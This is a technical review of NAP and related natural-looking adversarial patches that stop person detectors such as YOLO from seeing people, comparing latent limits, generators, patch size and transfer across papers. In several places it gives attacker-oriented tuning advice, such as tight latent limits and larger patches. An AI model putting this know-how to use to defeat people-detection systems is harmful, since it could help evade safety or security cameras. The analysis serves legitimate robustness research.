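An entry of 50 is also about seven times the largest number that the generator is likely to have received in training. Brock and colleagues trained their full model for about 165,000 iterations with 2,048 images in each batch. At 120 numbers per image, that is about 40 billion standard normal draws, the largest of which is typically a little under 7. NAP's BigGAN may have had a somewhat different training run, but even doubling the number of draws would barely change this maximum.

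BigGAN's design suggests what goes wrong when a code's entries are too large. The network splits $z$ into chunks, one for each resolution, and joins each chunk to a vector that represents the class. A linear projection of the two then sets how much a layer rescales and shifts its signals. If the entries of a chunk grow twentyfold, so does their contribution to the rescaling and shifting, while the contribution from the class stays the same. With large enough entries, the label "dog" would have little influence on the picture. Hu and colleagues write that BigGAN "can guarantee that the generated patch is a certain class", but this is probably true only while the code stays near the range used in training.

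The arithmetic implies that $\tau=50$ is a very weak image prior, although Hu and colleagues do not say so. It excludes only latent codes far beyond any used in training. NAP's published patches still look like dogs, which suggests that the search doesn't usually reach the limit.

The step size gives a rough estimate of how far the search can move the code. An entry that always moved in the same direction would reach the limit early in the run. But if each step of 0.01 went in a random direction, all 77,000 updates together would shift an entry by only about $0.01\times\sqrt{77{,}000}\approx 2.8$, and a typical code would grow from a length of 11 to about 32. A real search falls between these two cases, and the learning rate and the number of epochs may do more than $\tau$ to keep the picture natural.

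Shrinking the code can also make the patch look less natural. Brock and colleagues found that some of their larger models produced garish, saturated pictures from truncated codes, because truncation changes the distribution of codes that the generator receives. Only 16% of their models tolerated truncation, but adding a training penalty that makes the generator smoother raised this to 60%. An attacker who tightens $\tau$ therefore needs a generator that handles small codes well.

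### Experiments that vary the limit

To test how the code affects the picture, Hu and colleagues made five patches whose codes had different largest entries and asked ten people to rank the patches by naturalness. Patches whose codes had larger entries tended to look less natural and to hide people better from YOLOv4tiny. This small ranking is their only survey evidence about the size of the entries, because their larger surveys compared NAP with other attacks and with real pictures.

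The result fits the theory, but there was only one patch at each size. Naturalness, attack strength and code size also depend on the starting code, and Hu and colleagues do not say whether the five searches started from the same one. Chance would put five patches in perfect order once in 120 times, so if they did line up perfectly, the trend is probably real. But five patches are too few to show how much naturalness or attack strength changes as the limit rises, for example from 3 to 10.

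*DAP* (2023), a paper about a pixel-optimized patch made without a GAN, includes a more direct test. It reports re-runs of NAP against YOLOv3 with three values of $\tau$ and otherwise similar settings. Without any distortions in training, the results were:

| Latent limit $\tau$ | Detector's mAP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.81% |
| 50 | 47.57% |
| 100 | 49.67% |

The paper also shows the resulting patches and describes those made with lower limits as more natural-looking. It concludes that lowering the limit makes patches more realistic but weakens the attack. The paper repeats the experiment with distortions added during training as part of its argument about printed patches.

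The figures support that conclusion only weakly. Raising the limit from 1 to 50 lowered the mAP by 5.24 points, but raising it again to 100 increased it by 2.10. Every code allowed at $\tau=50$ is also allowed at $\tau=100$, so the strongest patch available at 100 must be at least as strong as the strongest at 50. The search at 100 must therefore have missed a better patch, or the two measurements differ by chance. If the entries seldom reach 50, the two limits are effectively the same, and the 2.10 points come entirely from other differences between the runs.

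The 5.24-point gap between the limits of 1 and 50 could also be chance. In the *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, three NAP patches that differed in their starting codes had a standard deviation of 4.44 points. Those patches targeted YOLOv4tiny, but if results vary as much against YOLOv3, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the gap. With this much variation, establishing a 5.24-point difference would take about six runs at each limit.

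Hu and colleagues report 34.93% for their original NAP patch against YOLOv3 with $\tau=50$, while the re-run in *DAP* ended at 47.57% with the same limit. This gap of 12.64 points is more than twice the apparent effect of changing $\tau$ from 1 to 50. It might come from the starting code, the extra optimization that Hu and colleagues gave their patches, or some difference in the set-up.

The attack still worked at $\tau=1$. Hu and colleagues measured 74.17% for a plain grey patch against YOLOv3, about 21 points above the 52.81% at $\tau=1$. The two figures come from different laboratories, but a gap that large suggests that codes no longer than an ordinary draw can do much more than cover part of a person. An attacker who cares about appearance could reasonably start with a limit between 1 and 3 and loosen it only if the attack is too weak.

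### StyleGAN2 rescales the code

The arithmetic for BigGAN doesn't carry over to StyleGAN2, which usually rescales $z$ before using it. In *networks stylegan2*, a public copy of the StyleGAN2 software, the first operation on a code of 512 numbers is

$$\tilde z=\frac{z}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512}z_i^2}}.$$

Rescaling gives every code a length of $\sqrt{512}\approx 22.6$, so $z$ and $10z$ produce the same picture, apart from the random noise that StyleGAN2 can add to fine details. Karras and colleagues also describe the input space of the original StyleGAN as normalized.

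With this step in place, the latent limit excludes no pictures, so the same pictures are reachable with $\tau=1$ as with $\tau=50$. Dividing any code by a large enough number brings every entry below $\tau$ without changing the picture. Clipping can still change the path a search takes, because it changes the ratios between entries, which do affect the picture. For example, clipping entries of 60 and 30 at 50 changes their ratio from 2 to 1.67.

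Rescaling also keeps the code within the range that training covered. A standard normal distribution favours no direction, so codes of the same length are all equally likely. The search therefore cannot move far outside the training range, as it can with BigGAN. Hu and colleagues used a StyleGAN2 that someone else had trained, and they do not say whether their software rescaled the code. If it did, the limit of 50 did almost nothing to keep their anime faces natural.

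The unrealistic StyleGAN patches that Guesmi and colleagues obtained suggest that staying within the training range isn't enough. Even an ordinary generator can produce some bad images. In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues propose that when the discriminator penalizes broken images during training, the generator can improve quickly by stretching the parts of the latent space that give good images. The broken images remain, squeezed into small regions where the picture changes rapidly as the latent code changes.

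A random draw seldom lands in one of these small regions, but an attacker's search might well. Gradient descent favours directions in which the generator's output changes quickly, and a broken image may also help the attack if the detector responds to it strongly. This is an inference from two separate findings. It would explain why a generator that produces good pictures from random codes can produce bad ones under attack.

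StyleGAN2's training discourages such regions with a penalty that pushes the generator to change the picture by a similar amount for every small step of a given size. Two generators trained on cat photographs scored equally on a standard measure of image quality, but the average rate of change was 924 for the original StyleGAN and 387 for StyleGAN2. Karras and colleagues found that images from regions with low rates of change usually looked better. An attacker could also measure the rate of change and reject codes where it is high, though this takes extra computation.

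### Truncation in the intermediate code

StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 offer a more effective way to limit the search. Truncation can act on the intermediate code $w=f(z)$, the output of the mapping network $f$, instead of on $z$. Averaging $f(z)$ over many random codes gives a centre, $\bar w$. Truncation then moves each code towards it:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi(w-\bar w),\qquad \psi<1.$$

With $\psi=0.5$, every code moves halfway to the centre. With $\psi=0$, a generator trained on faces always produces the same average face. For their example pictures, Karras and colleagues used $\psi=0.7$ in the coarse layers and no truncation in the fine layers. They report that truncation in $w$ works reliably without changing the training loss, unlike BigGAN's truncation in $z$.

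Unlike $\tau$, $\psi$ can reduce the set of images available for a StyleGAN2 patch, because it shrinks the distance from $\bar w$. An attacker could still search over $z$, applying truncation before generating each patch and backpropagating through both the generator and the truncation. Hu and colleagues clipped $z$ and mention no truncation in $w$, so their StyleGAN2 results do not show how much this stronger prior would weaken the attack.

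Another option is to search over $w$ directly. The software in *networks stylegan2* accepts $w$ as an input and can skip the mapping network. This search might get stuck less often because the mapping from $w$ to the picture is less curved. Karras and colleagues explain why with an imaginary training set that contains no long-haired men. Since every $z$ must give a plausible picture, the space of $z$ has to bend around the missing combination. The space of $w$ doesn't need to follow a fixed distribution, so hair length and sex can vary along straighter lines.

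The same freedom makes a patch found by searching $w$ more likely to look unnatural. The space of $w$ may contain points that the mapping network never produces from any $z$, and the generator handles such points badly. Searching over $z$ avoids them. In the imaginary training set, a straight path in $w$ could lead to the missing combination. A direct search over $w$ would therefore need its own limit, such as a maximum distance from $\bar w$.

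NAP searches only $z$, even with StyleGAN2. Pavlitskaya and colleagues didn't have to choose between $z$ and $w$, because neither of their generators, BigGAN and DCGAN (an early and much smaller GAN), has a separate intermediate code.

### Classes and generators

The other safeguard is the choice of subject. Hu and colleagues used dogs for most BigGAN experiments and also made patches of a bulbul (a songbird), a penguin and a peacock. They appear to have trained each of these against a different detector. The table below compares each one with the dog patch trained against the same detector.

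| Detector | Subject | mAP with this subject | mAP with the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Bulbul | 23.40% | 12.06% |
| YOLOv3tiny | Penguin | 12.57% | 10.02% |
| YOLOv4tiny | Peacock | 25.16% | 8.67% |

The dog patch was stronger in all three cases, but Hu and colleagues also gave dogs the most attention. The penguin patch was 2.55 points weaker, which is well within the variation between starting codes. The peacock patch is more fairly compared with the average of 14.95% that dog patches achieved from three starting codes. It was about 10 points worse than that average, or 2.3 standard deviations, which suggests that the subject probably does make a difference.

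The penguin patch, which Hu and colleagues trained against YOLOv3tiny, lowered YOLOv4tiny's mAP to 19.10%. The peacock patch lowered it less, even though it was trained against YOLOv4tiny itself. The subject and the starting code together can thus matter more than training against the detector being attacked. Separating their effects would require training several patches of each subject against one detector. The supplement shows more patches trained against YOLOv4tiny, including a strawberry, an elephant and a castle, but gives no scores for them. Yan and colleagues found even larger differences between subjects in their diffusion-based attack.

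StyleGAN2 gave much weaker patches than BigGAN. The three anime faces that Hu and colleagues made with it to attack YOLOv4tiny scored 36.10%, 34.34% and 40.24%. Their average is about 37%, compared with about 15% for BigGAN's dogs. The gap is far larger than the spread within either group, so luck with starting codes is unlikely to explain it. The faces still did better than a plain white patch.

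StyleGAN2's code has 512 numbers and BigGAN's has 120, so a longer code did not make the attack stronger. The variety of images a generator produces probably matters more. BigGAN's dogs differ in breed, posture, distance and background, whereas an anime generator produces a similar arrangement of eyes, hair and skin every time. Wang and Ponce's measurements are consistent with this, since only 7 of 512 directions accounted for nearly all the image change in a StyleGAN2 trained on faces. But the two generators also differ in architecture, resolution and training data, and Hu and colleagues did not test them with the same subject.

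They also see a trade-off between naturalness and attack strength among the three faces. Three patches are too few to confirm it, since the scores span less than 6 points and different starting codes could easily produce a spread that small.

### Patches that turned black

Pavlitskaya and colleagues give the most detailed account of a search whose patches stopped looking natural. They attacked YOLOv3 on photographs from COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They placed a single patch at a fixed position and tried to suppress detections of all the objects around it, whereas NAP pastes a patch on every person. Their task is harder because the patch has to affect bounding boxes it doesn't cover.

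The researchers first optimized pixels directly, on one photograph of a street with cyclists and cars. A 100 × 100 pixel patch removed every detection after 7,000 epochs. An 80 × 80 patch, about 4% of the image, did so after 5,000 epochs with a high learning rate, but still failed after 15,000 epochs with low learning rates. A 60 × 60 patch always left at least one detection. These noisy patches were the baseline for the natural-looking ones.

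Two generators produced the flower patches. One was the BigGAN trained on ImageNet, with the class set to "daisy". The other was a DCGAN that the researchers trained on 1,385 flower photographs. They selected these from a public collection of 4,242 by removing scenes such as whole fields of flowers or people holding bouquets. The DCGAN has no class label, so its patches could show different kinds of flower during the search.

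After 1,000 epochs, a DCGAN patch enlarged to 100 × 100 pixels and placed on a cyclist kept the detector from finding the person, the bicycle and a car behind them, and lowered its confidence in another car from 0.76 to 0.53. But the patch got darker with each epoch, and so did a version at the generator's original 64 × 64 pixels. The black daisy from BigGAN, mentioned earlier, turned black in the same way.

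Pavlitskaya and colleagues do not explain the darkening, but several causes are plausible. Their loss rewards smoothness, and a uniformly black patch is as smooth as possible. They also describe no limit on the latent code during the search. Both generators end by squeezing each pixel value into a fixed range, so an extreme enough code can push every pixel to the dark end. Dark areas may also suppress detections well.

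They tried two remedies. The first, which they call latent shift, blends random values into the patch by interpolation in every epoch before they paste it on the photograph. The second, borrowed from Thys and colleagues, randomly changes the patch's contrast by up to 20%, shifts its brightness by up to 0.1 and adds noise of up to 0.1.

| Generator | Latent shift | Random contrast, brightness and noise |
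|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | The patch resembled noise and attacked less well | The patch still showed a flower after 5,000 epochs, with a slightly weaker attack |
| BigGAN | The background turned black but the flowers stayed visible | The background resembled a field, and the attack was about as strong |

The random changes worked for both generators, although researchers normally use them to make patches survive printing and changes in lighting. One likely reason is that the detector no longer receives the exact shade the generator produces, so making a dark grey patch pure black gains the attacker little. With BigGAN and the random changes, the detector still found one car with a confidence of 0.75 after 7,000 epochs, but 3,000 more epochs suppressed that detection too.

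This evidence comes from a single photograph, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues judged the patches' appearance themselves. The results show that the darkening can happen and that these remedies can prevent it, but not how often either occurs. Hu and colleagues, by comparison, found that blur and occlusion made patches less realistic, which suggests that the effect on appearance depends on the distortion.

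### Training the generator together with the patch

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tested a generator that was not fixed. They trained a DCGAN on the flower pictures while optimizing a patch's latent code, hoping the generator would learn both to draw flowers and to fool the detector. To keep the two tasks apart, one version used fresh random codes to train the GAN and a separate, persistent code for the patch.

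The results depended on how often and when they updated the generator:

- With one ordinary GAN update before each patch update, the patches were badly distorted and had no effect on nearby objects.
- With a second generator update that also took the detector's loss into account, the patches looked like flowers. The subject changed from a dandelion at 2,000 epochs to a daisy at 4,000, and the detector missed the person under the patch.
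- With a single generator update after the discriminator and the patch, the attack suppressed more nearby objects, but the generator did not learn to draw flowers.

The second version gave the best balance, but its attack was weaker than that of the conspicuous patches and did not improve steadily. In one test, the detector's confidence in a nearby car was 0.52 after 2,500 epochs and rose to 0.68 after 5,000.

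Joint training may not keep patches natural, because the detector's loss can change the flowers the generator produces and so shift the image prior the attacker relies on. A fixed generator avoids this, and it also gave better-looking pictures in these experiments. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed generator, though, because Pavlitskaya and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train a BigGAN jointly and trained only the smaller DCGAN that way.

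### A plain black square as a control

In their last experiment, Pavlitskaya and colleagues made universal patches, each meant to work on many photographs. They selected 1,146 COCO photographs with people, cars or bicycles, trained on 1,101 of them for 1,000 epochs and tested on the other 45. They also trained a daisy patch on the INRIA photographs with NAP's software and included an unoptimized plain black square.

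They did not treat the detector's own boxes as ground truth, as Hu and colleagues did, so the detector scores well below 100% without an attack.

| Patch | mAP | AP for people | AP for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 80.3% | 7.9% |
| Plain black square | 4.2% | 55.2% | 3.1% |
| Pixel optimization | 3.4% | 28.4% | 0.0% |
| NAP, daisy | 3.8% | 40.4% | 1.2% |
| BigGAN with latent shift | 3.8% | 41.8% | 0.3% |
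| BigGAN with random changes, first patch | 4.4% | 39.3% | 0.4% |
| BigGAN with random changes, second patch | 4.1% | 32.0% | 0.3% |
| DCGAN with random changes | 3.8% | 41.2% | 0.3% |
| Joint training | 3.9% | 46.0% | 0.3% |

The black square, which has no adversarial content, lowers mAP about as much as every attack does, and slightly more than one of the BigGAN patches. Pavlitskaya and colleagues are right that every approach reduced mAP drastically, but since the black square did too, the fall from 43.8% to about 4% is no evidence that latent search, or even pixel optimization, achieved anything.

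The mAP is also a poor measure here because it averages many classes, some of which may have only one or two examples in the 45 test photographs. Covering or disturbing a single object could bring such a class close to zero. The average can't be of people, cars and bicycles alone, because those three would average about 30% without an attack. For the black square, people and cars alone contribute 58.3 points to the sum, so an average of 4.2% requires at least 14 classes. Most of the classes must therefore be objects other than those that define the test set.

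The AP for people is more informative. The black square lowered it by 25.1 points, pixel optimization by 51.9, and the patches from generators by 34.3 to 48.3. All the optimized patches did better than the black square, but the square still had nearly half the effect of pixel optimization and between half and three quarters of the effect of the generated patches. The AP for cars and bicycles adds little information because it was only 7.9% and 2.2%, respectively, before any attack.

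Which generator attacks better also depends on the measure. Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that the DCGAN and joint training attacked better than the pretrained BigGAN, and that BigGAN's patches looked the most natural. The DCGAN's universal daisy was so distorted that it no longer resembled a flower. By mAP, the DCGAN has a small lead over the two BigGAN patches with random changes. By AP for people, both of those BigGAN patches beat the DCGAN and joint training, so the more natural-looking generator also gave the stronger attack.

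Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The two BigGAN patches with random changes are listed under the same method, but their AP for people differs by 7.3 points. NAP's daisy, at 40.4%, is within 2 points of three patches that Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained specifically for this task, even though the daisy was trained on people's clothing in a different set of photographs. Because of that difference in training, they warn against comparing NAP directly with their own patches.

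In the control, a plain black square suppressed detections without any optimization, so the black daisy's success in hiding a nearby person doesn't show that the search found a pattern to which the detector was especially vulnerable. The evidence is stronger in NAP's usual setting, where the patch is on the person. Against YOLOv4tiny, plain white and grey patches left the mAP at about 60% and 65%, while dog patches lowered it to about 15% on average.

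## How much attack strength the natural look costs

Hu and colleagues measured how much attack strength a patch loses by looking natural. They compared NAP's dog patches with the pixel-optimized patch of Thys and colleagues (the Thys patch), which could be shaped freely, on the 288 test photographs in INRIA. Plain grey, plain white and random-noise patches served as controls. The table gives each detector's mAP in percent.

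| Detector | Grey | White | Random noise | NAP, trained on this detector | NAP, trained on YOLOv2 | Thys patch, trained on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66 | 69.63 | 75.03 | 12.06 | 12.06 | 2.13 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17 | 74.93 | 73.75 | 34.93 | 43.50 | 22.51 |
| YOLOv3tiny | 67.52 | 66.45 | 78.91 | 10.02 | 32.12 | 8.74 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52 | 72.48 | 76.71 | 22.63 | 50.56 | 12.89 |
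| YOLOv4tiny | 64.74 | 59.66 | 75.74 | 8.67 | 24.89 | 3.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54 | 65.40 | 73.00 | 42.47 | 52.54 | 39.41 |

An attack's effect should be measured by how far it pushes the score below the level a grey square produces. On YOLOv4tiny, NAP pushes the score 56.07 points below that level and the Thys patch 61.49, so NAP achieves 91% of the Thys patch's effect. On YOLOv2, it achieves 86%. Measuring from 100% instead would raise these figures to 94% and 90%, because it would also count the drop that any grey square causes.

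NAP's share across the six detectors ranges from 76% on YOLOv3 to 98% on YOLOv3tiny. But this comparison favours NAP, which used a patch trained on each detector, while the Thys patch was trained only on YOLOv2. On YOLOv2, the only detector where both attacks are white-box, the score under NAP is more than five times as high as under the Thys patch. The YOLOv4tiny figure also comes from a lucky starting code. Using the average of 14.95% over three starts lowers NAP's share on that detector from 91% to 81%.

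The choice of control hardly matters for patches this strong, but it can determine whether a weak patch counts as an attack. UPC, an earlier camouflage patch optimized on Faster R-CNN, leaves that detector at 61.87%, which is 11 points better than random noise but no better than plain grey. For a natural-looking patch, the most relevant control may be an ordinary, unoptimized picture. Lin and colleagues tested one, apparently an image straight from their diffusion model, and YOLOv4tiny scored 63.84%, almost the same as with grey.

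### The cost on unfamiliar detectors

An attacker often won't know which detector a camera system runs, so a patch has to work on detectors it wasn't trained on. The last two columns of the table compare two patches trained on YOLOv2. The Thys patch is stronger on all six detectors, including Faster R-CNN, where it leaves 39.41%, compared with 52.54% for the NAP patch.

The natural look weakens the attack a little on a detector the patch was trained on, but by about half on the five detectors that neither patch was trained on. Relative to the grey baseline, NAP achieves 65% of the Thys patch's effect on YOLOv4tiny, 60% on YOLOv3tiny, 59% on YOLOv3, 41% on Faster R-CNN and 30% on YOLOv4. On average, NAP lowers the score by 26 points from that baseline, compared with 50 for the Thys patch.

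This gap in transfer is somewhat surprising. An image prior rules out fine noise that exploits the quirks of a single detector, so one might expect it to help transfer, and work on face recognition does report better transfer for patches made with a generator. Part of the gap may be unrelated to appearance, however. Thys and colleagues randomly distorted their patch during training, which could have made it less dependent on YOLOv2, while Hu and colleagues did not distort the NAP patches in this table.

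Hu and colleagues found it surprising that NAP worked as well as it did on other detectors. Some patches do transfer well, such as the one trained on YOLOv3tiny, which lowers YOLOv4tiny's score to 18.61%. Other pairs show practically no transfer. The YOLOv3 patch leaves Faster R-CNN at 61.78%, slightly above its score with a plain grey patch, and the YOLOv4tiny patch leaves it at 59.97%. The YOLOv3tiny patch leaves YOLOv4 at 65.13%, against 66.52% for the grey patch. Measured from 100% instead of from the grey patch, all three would appear to remove at least a third of the detector's score.

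Faster R-CNN seems to be a hard target in general. The NAP patch trained on it scores lower on YOLOv2 (28.26%) and YOLOv4tiny (29.06%) than on Faster R-CNN itself (42.47%).

### Buying strength back with size

An attacker who wants a natural-looking patch can make up for its weaker attack by printing it larger. Hu and colleagues tested a NAP patch at six sizes on YOLOv4tiny and grouped the people in the photographs by how much of the image their bounding box filled.

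| Patch scale | AP, all people | AP, box up to 20% of the image | AP, box over 20% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.04% | 94.82% | 100.0% |
| 0.10 | 74.60% | 75.48% | 55.17% |
| 0.15 | 36.82% | 36.50% | 44.83% |
| 0.20 | 17.27% | 16.91% | 27.59% |
| 0.25 | 5.92% | 5.39% | 21.98% |
| 0.30 | 1.64% | 1.41% | 13.50% |

The size test gave 17.27% at scale 0.2, the standard size, but the main results give 8.67%, and Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have used a patch from a different starting code, since patches from the two weaker starting codes apparently scored about 18% on this detector. Or they may have run the size test before the extra optimization used for the patches in the main results. Either way, the trend with size should hold if they used the same patch at every size.

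Increasing the patch size from 0.2 to 0.25 cuts the AP by about two thirds. At 0.3 the AP falls to 1.64%, below the 3.25% that the Thys patch reaches at the standard size. A moderately larger picture of a dog is thus enough to make up for the lost attack strength on this detector, at least in digital tests. However, this comparison favors NAP, because the Thys patch would also get stronger with size. A larger grey patch would also hide more of each person, and Hu and colleagues report no grey control at the other sizes.

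The paper concludes that people who appear larger are harder to hide. This holds at most scales, but the order reverses at a scale of 0.1. The scores for people with large boxes, 55.17%, 44.83% and 27.59%, match 16/29, 13/29 and 8/29, so that group probably had only 29 people, too few for a firm conclusion.

Patch sizes are also hard to compare across papers, because the same scale value could refer to different sizes. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a scale taken from Thys and colleagues, which they define as the patch's edge divided by the diagonal of the person's box. If a box is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, a patch at scale 0.2 fills 11.6% of it. If "0.2" instead meant 20% of the box's area, the patch would have 1.7 times the area. Scores change so steeply with size that this difference could affect them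 more than the choice between NAP and the Thys patch.

### NAP as a baseline in later papers

Most of the later natural-looking attacks on person detectors search a diffusion model instead of a GAN. They usually report NAP's scores for comparison, often copying them from published results. For example, *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists NAP's published scores for five YOLO detectors next to those of its own cat patches.

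Copying NAP's published figures skews the comparison because those figures reflect a lucky start. On YOLOv4tiny, Chen and colleagues' patch scores 15.48%, which looks far worse than NAP's 8.67% but is about as good as an average NAP run. On YOLOv4, it is unclear which patch is stronger, because Chen and colleagues report 19.34% for their own patch in one table and 26.34% in another, and NAP's 22.63% lies between the two.

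Three papers add new measurements. Lin and colleagues tested the NAP patch trained on YOLOv4tiny, without retraining it, on nine detectors, including three that Hu and colleagues had not used. One of those three was the transformer-based Deformable DETR. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) repeats Hu and colleagues' figures for five older detectors and adds scores for YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used 13 attack methods, including NAP, to make new patches in a white-box setting against a pool of 11 detectors.

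| Source | Detector | Was NAP retrained? | NAP | Thys patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Deformable DETR | No | 55.85% | 34.46% |
| | YOLOv5s | No | 38.19% | 34.00% |
| | YOLOv7-tiny | No | 29.20% | 20.81% |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* | YOLOv5 | Not stated | 19.83% | 13.39% |
| | YOLOv8 | Not stated | 25.47% | 16.24% |
| | YOLOv9 | Not stated | 24.12% | 15.78% |
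| Zheng and colleagues | Apparently an average over detectors | Yes | 73.48% | 33.89% |

The Thys patch is the strongest attack in every row. None of the three papers gives the size of the digital patches alongside these scores, so the scores can be compared reliably only within a row.

Lin and colleagues' results are the easiest to interpret because they include controls. With their unoptimized picture as the baseline, NAP achieves 90% of the Thys patch's effect on YOLOv5s, 78% on YOLOv7-tiny and 37% on Deformable DETR. Both patches were trained on YOLO detectors, so NAP falls furthest behind on the architecture least like those used in training, as it did on Faster R-CNN. The choice of control makes a large difference on YOLOv7-tiny, where random noise alone lowers the score to 48.81%, about 10 points below the score with the unoptimized picture.

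Over all nine detectors, NAP averages 36.99%, the Thys patch 19.86% and the unoptimized picture 66.21%. The diffusion patch that Lin and colleagues trained on all nine detectors together averages 32.35%, which supports their claim that their patches attack better than NAP. But the one they trained on YOLOv4tiny, as NAP was, averages 38.35%, so a more modern generator did not by itself make the patch transfer better.

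In the 2026 scores, NAP is 6 to 9 points behind the Thys patch on the newer YOLO versions. NAP's figures for the older detectors were copied from results with retrained patches, so its patches for YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 were probably retrained too. There is no grey control, so the share of the effect that those 6 to 9 points represent is unknown.

Zheng and colleagues' result is by far the worst for NAP. The score of 73.48% is higher than the average of about 68% for a grey patch in Hu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the retrained NAP patches did little more than cover people. The Thys patch also did worse than in the original comparison, but it still had a large effect. Different detectors may explain some of this, and the 100% baseline may not apply. Another likely cause is that NAP depends on starting codes and careful tuning, and a benchmark of 13 attacks leaves little time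 to tune each one. The diffusion patches of Lin and colleagues did almost as badly in the same benchmark, at 71.23%.

Defences could reverse the ranking, since many look for the noisy texture of conspicuous patches. Lin and colleagues tested Segment and Complete (SAC), which locates a patch and removes it from the image before detection. With SAC in front of YOLOv2, NAP became the stronger attack, as the score rose from 2.68% to 24.53% under the Thys patch but only from 12.06% to 16.32% under NAP.

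Zheng and colleagues did not find such a reversal. With each of the six defences they compared, the Thys patch still left a lower score than NAP. Under SAC, for example, the score was 52.37% with the Thys patch and 73.47% with NAP. They also report that most defences barely improve the score under NAP, and they count this as a failure of the defences, but NAP had done little damage in the first place. A natural look therefore helps against a defence only if the patch was a strong attack to begin with.

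### Three possible causes

NAP could be weaker than a pixel-optimized patch for three reasons. Natural-looking pictures may all be less effective against detectors, the generator may be unable to make the strongest of those pictures, or the search may miss the strongest picture the generator can make. The effects of these causes can add up.

Let $s$ be the mAP under the patch that NAP finds. Let $m_{all}$ be the lowest mAP that any patch of the same size could achieve, $m_{nat}$ the lowest for any natural-looking patch, and $m_{gen}$ the lowest for any natural-looking patch that the generator can produce. Then

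$$s-m_{all}=(m_{nat}-m_{all})+(m_{gen}-m_{nat})+(s-m_{gen}).$$

The three brackets are the attack strength lost to requiring a natural look, to the generator's limited range and to imperfect search. None can be negative as long as the patch that NAP finds looks natural. Nobody knows the three minima, but every published patch puts an upper bound on at least one of them.

**Imperfect search.** The evidence here is the most direct. On YOLOv4tiny, an average NAP run scores 14.95%, but Hu and colleagues published a patch from the same generator that scores 8.67%. Imperfect search therefore accounts for at least 6.28 points of the gap for an average run. The whole gap cannot exceed 14.95 points, because no score falls below zero, so search accounts for at least 42% of it. This estimate rests on only three runs.

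The transfer results contain more cases of the same kind:

- On YOLOv3, the patch trained on YOLOv3 scores 34.93%, while the one trained on YOLOv3tiny scores 28.81%. The search with access to the right detector missed a better patch from the same generator.
- One patch was trained jointly on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4tiny, and it averages 34.46% on those three. Four patches trained on a single detector do better on the same three, with averages between 26.34% and 32.12%. Two of the four were trained on detectors outside the group.
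- Hu and colleagues also trained patches under six kinds of distortion. In five cases, the resulting patch coped slightly worse with its own distortion than a patch trained without any. With random shifts in position, the scores were 31.63% and 30.15%.

The paper suggests that the latent space "might be too limited" to contain a patch that withstands every distortion. That may be right for all the distortions combined, where even the patch trained for them scored 60.44%. But a limited latent space cannot explain the results for the five distortions applied singly, because the better patch came from the same generator.

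The search minimizes a loss on the training photographs, but these scores are mAP on test photographs, so a patch could have the lowest training loss and still do worse on new images. Something like this may explain why the patch trained on INRIA scores 0.51% on MPII photographs while the patch trained on MPII itself scores 7.92%. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with a diffusion model (2.38% and 6.10%), so INRIA may simply be better training material. Computing the training loss of every existing patch on every detector would show which of these cases are true search failures, without any new training.

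The generator's limited range may explain some of the lost attack strength. A dog generator cannot draw everything that looks natural, and the subject of the picture does seem to affect the score. The diffusion patches of Lin and colleagues were also stronger than NAP on all six of the original detectors when each patch was trained on the detector it attacked. The margin was only 0.2 points on YOLOv4tiny but 8.2 on YOLOv4, where their patch scored 14.47%. If that patch looks natural, the natural look did not cause the 8.2-point gap. But Lin and colleagues changed the search as well as the generator, so the gain could come from either.

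Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of natural-looking and conspicuous patches and found little difference in the high frequencies. This is evidence against one plausible explanation of the range problem, that generators cannot produce the fine texture detectors are sensitive to. However, two patches can contain the same amount of fine detail arranged in very different ways.

Hu and colleagues consider a trade-off between natural appearance and attack strength inevitable. Attacks work by finding distortions that happen to trigger a strong response in a detector. Training on large datasets teaches detectors to ignore distortions that occur naturally, and the more natural a patch looks, the more it resembles those.

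The argument is reasonable for a typical natural picture but weaker for the best one. Random noise disrupts detectors no more than ordinary pictures do. In Lin and colleagues' tests, detectors averaged 72.78% with noise and 66.21% with the unoptimized picture. But optimization turns noise into a very strong attack, so the weakness of a typical natural picture is little evidence of how strong the best one can be.

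Many detectors are trained to report animals, so they do not learn to ignore pictures of animals as distortions. They may instead detect an animal-like patch as an object. Chen and colleagues observed that the detector labelled their printed patch as a cat.

Some results do fit Hu and colleagues' explanation. Three natural-looking attacks with different generators scored almost the same on YOLOv2, with 12.06% for NAP, 11.62% for Lin and colleagues and 11.73% for Chen and colleagues. The Thys patch reached 2.13%. A shared limit on how far natural-looking patches can lower the score would produce this pattern, but so might the loss. All three attacks minimize the product of objectness and person score, while Thys and colleagues got their best results by minimizing objectness alone.

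Other results give no sign that a natural look greatly weakens an attack. When Lin and colleagues removed the text prompt that kept their patch looking like a dog, the patch lost its natural appearance, but the score on YOLOv4tiny only fell from 8.45% to 8.21%. On Faster R-CNN, Zhang and colleagues measured 37.30% for a pixel-optimized patch trained on that detector, while Lin and colleagues' natural-looking patch scored 37.81%, though the two tests may differ in other ways. *BadPatch* (2024), which describes a diffusion attack that starts from a given picture, also reports natural-looking patches about as strong as the best conspicuous ones.

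### Experiments that would separate the causes

The total drop in attack strength first needs a cleaner measurement, because NAP and the Thys patch differ in their loss functions and training distortions as well as in whether a generator makes the picture. Running pixel optimization with NAP's loss function, photographs and settings on each detector would remove the first two differences.

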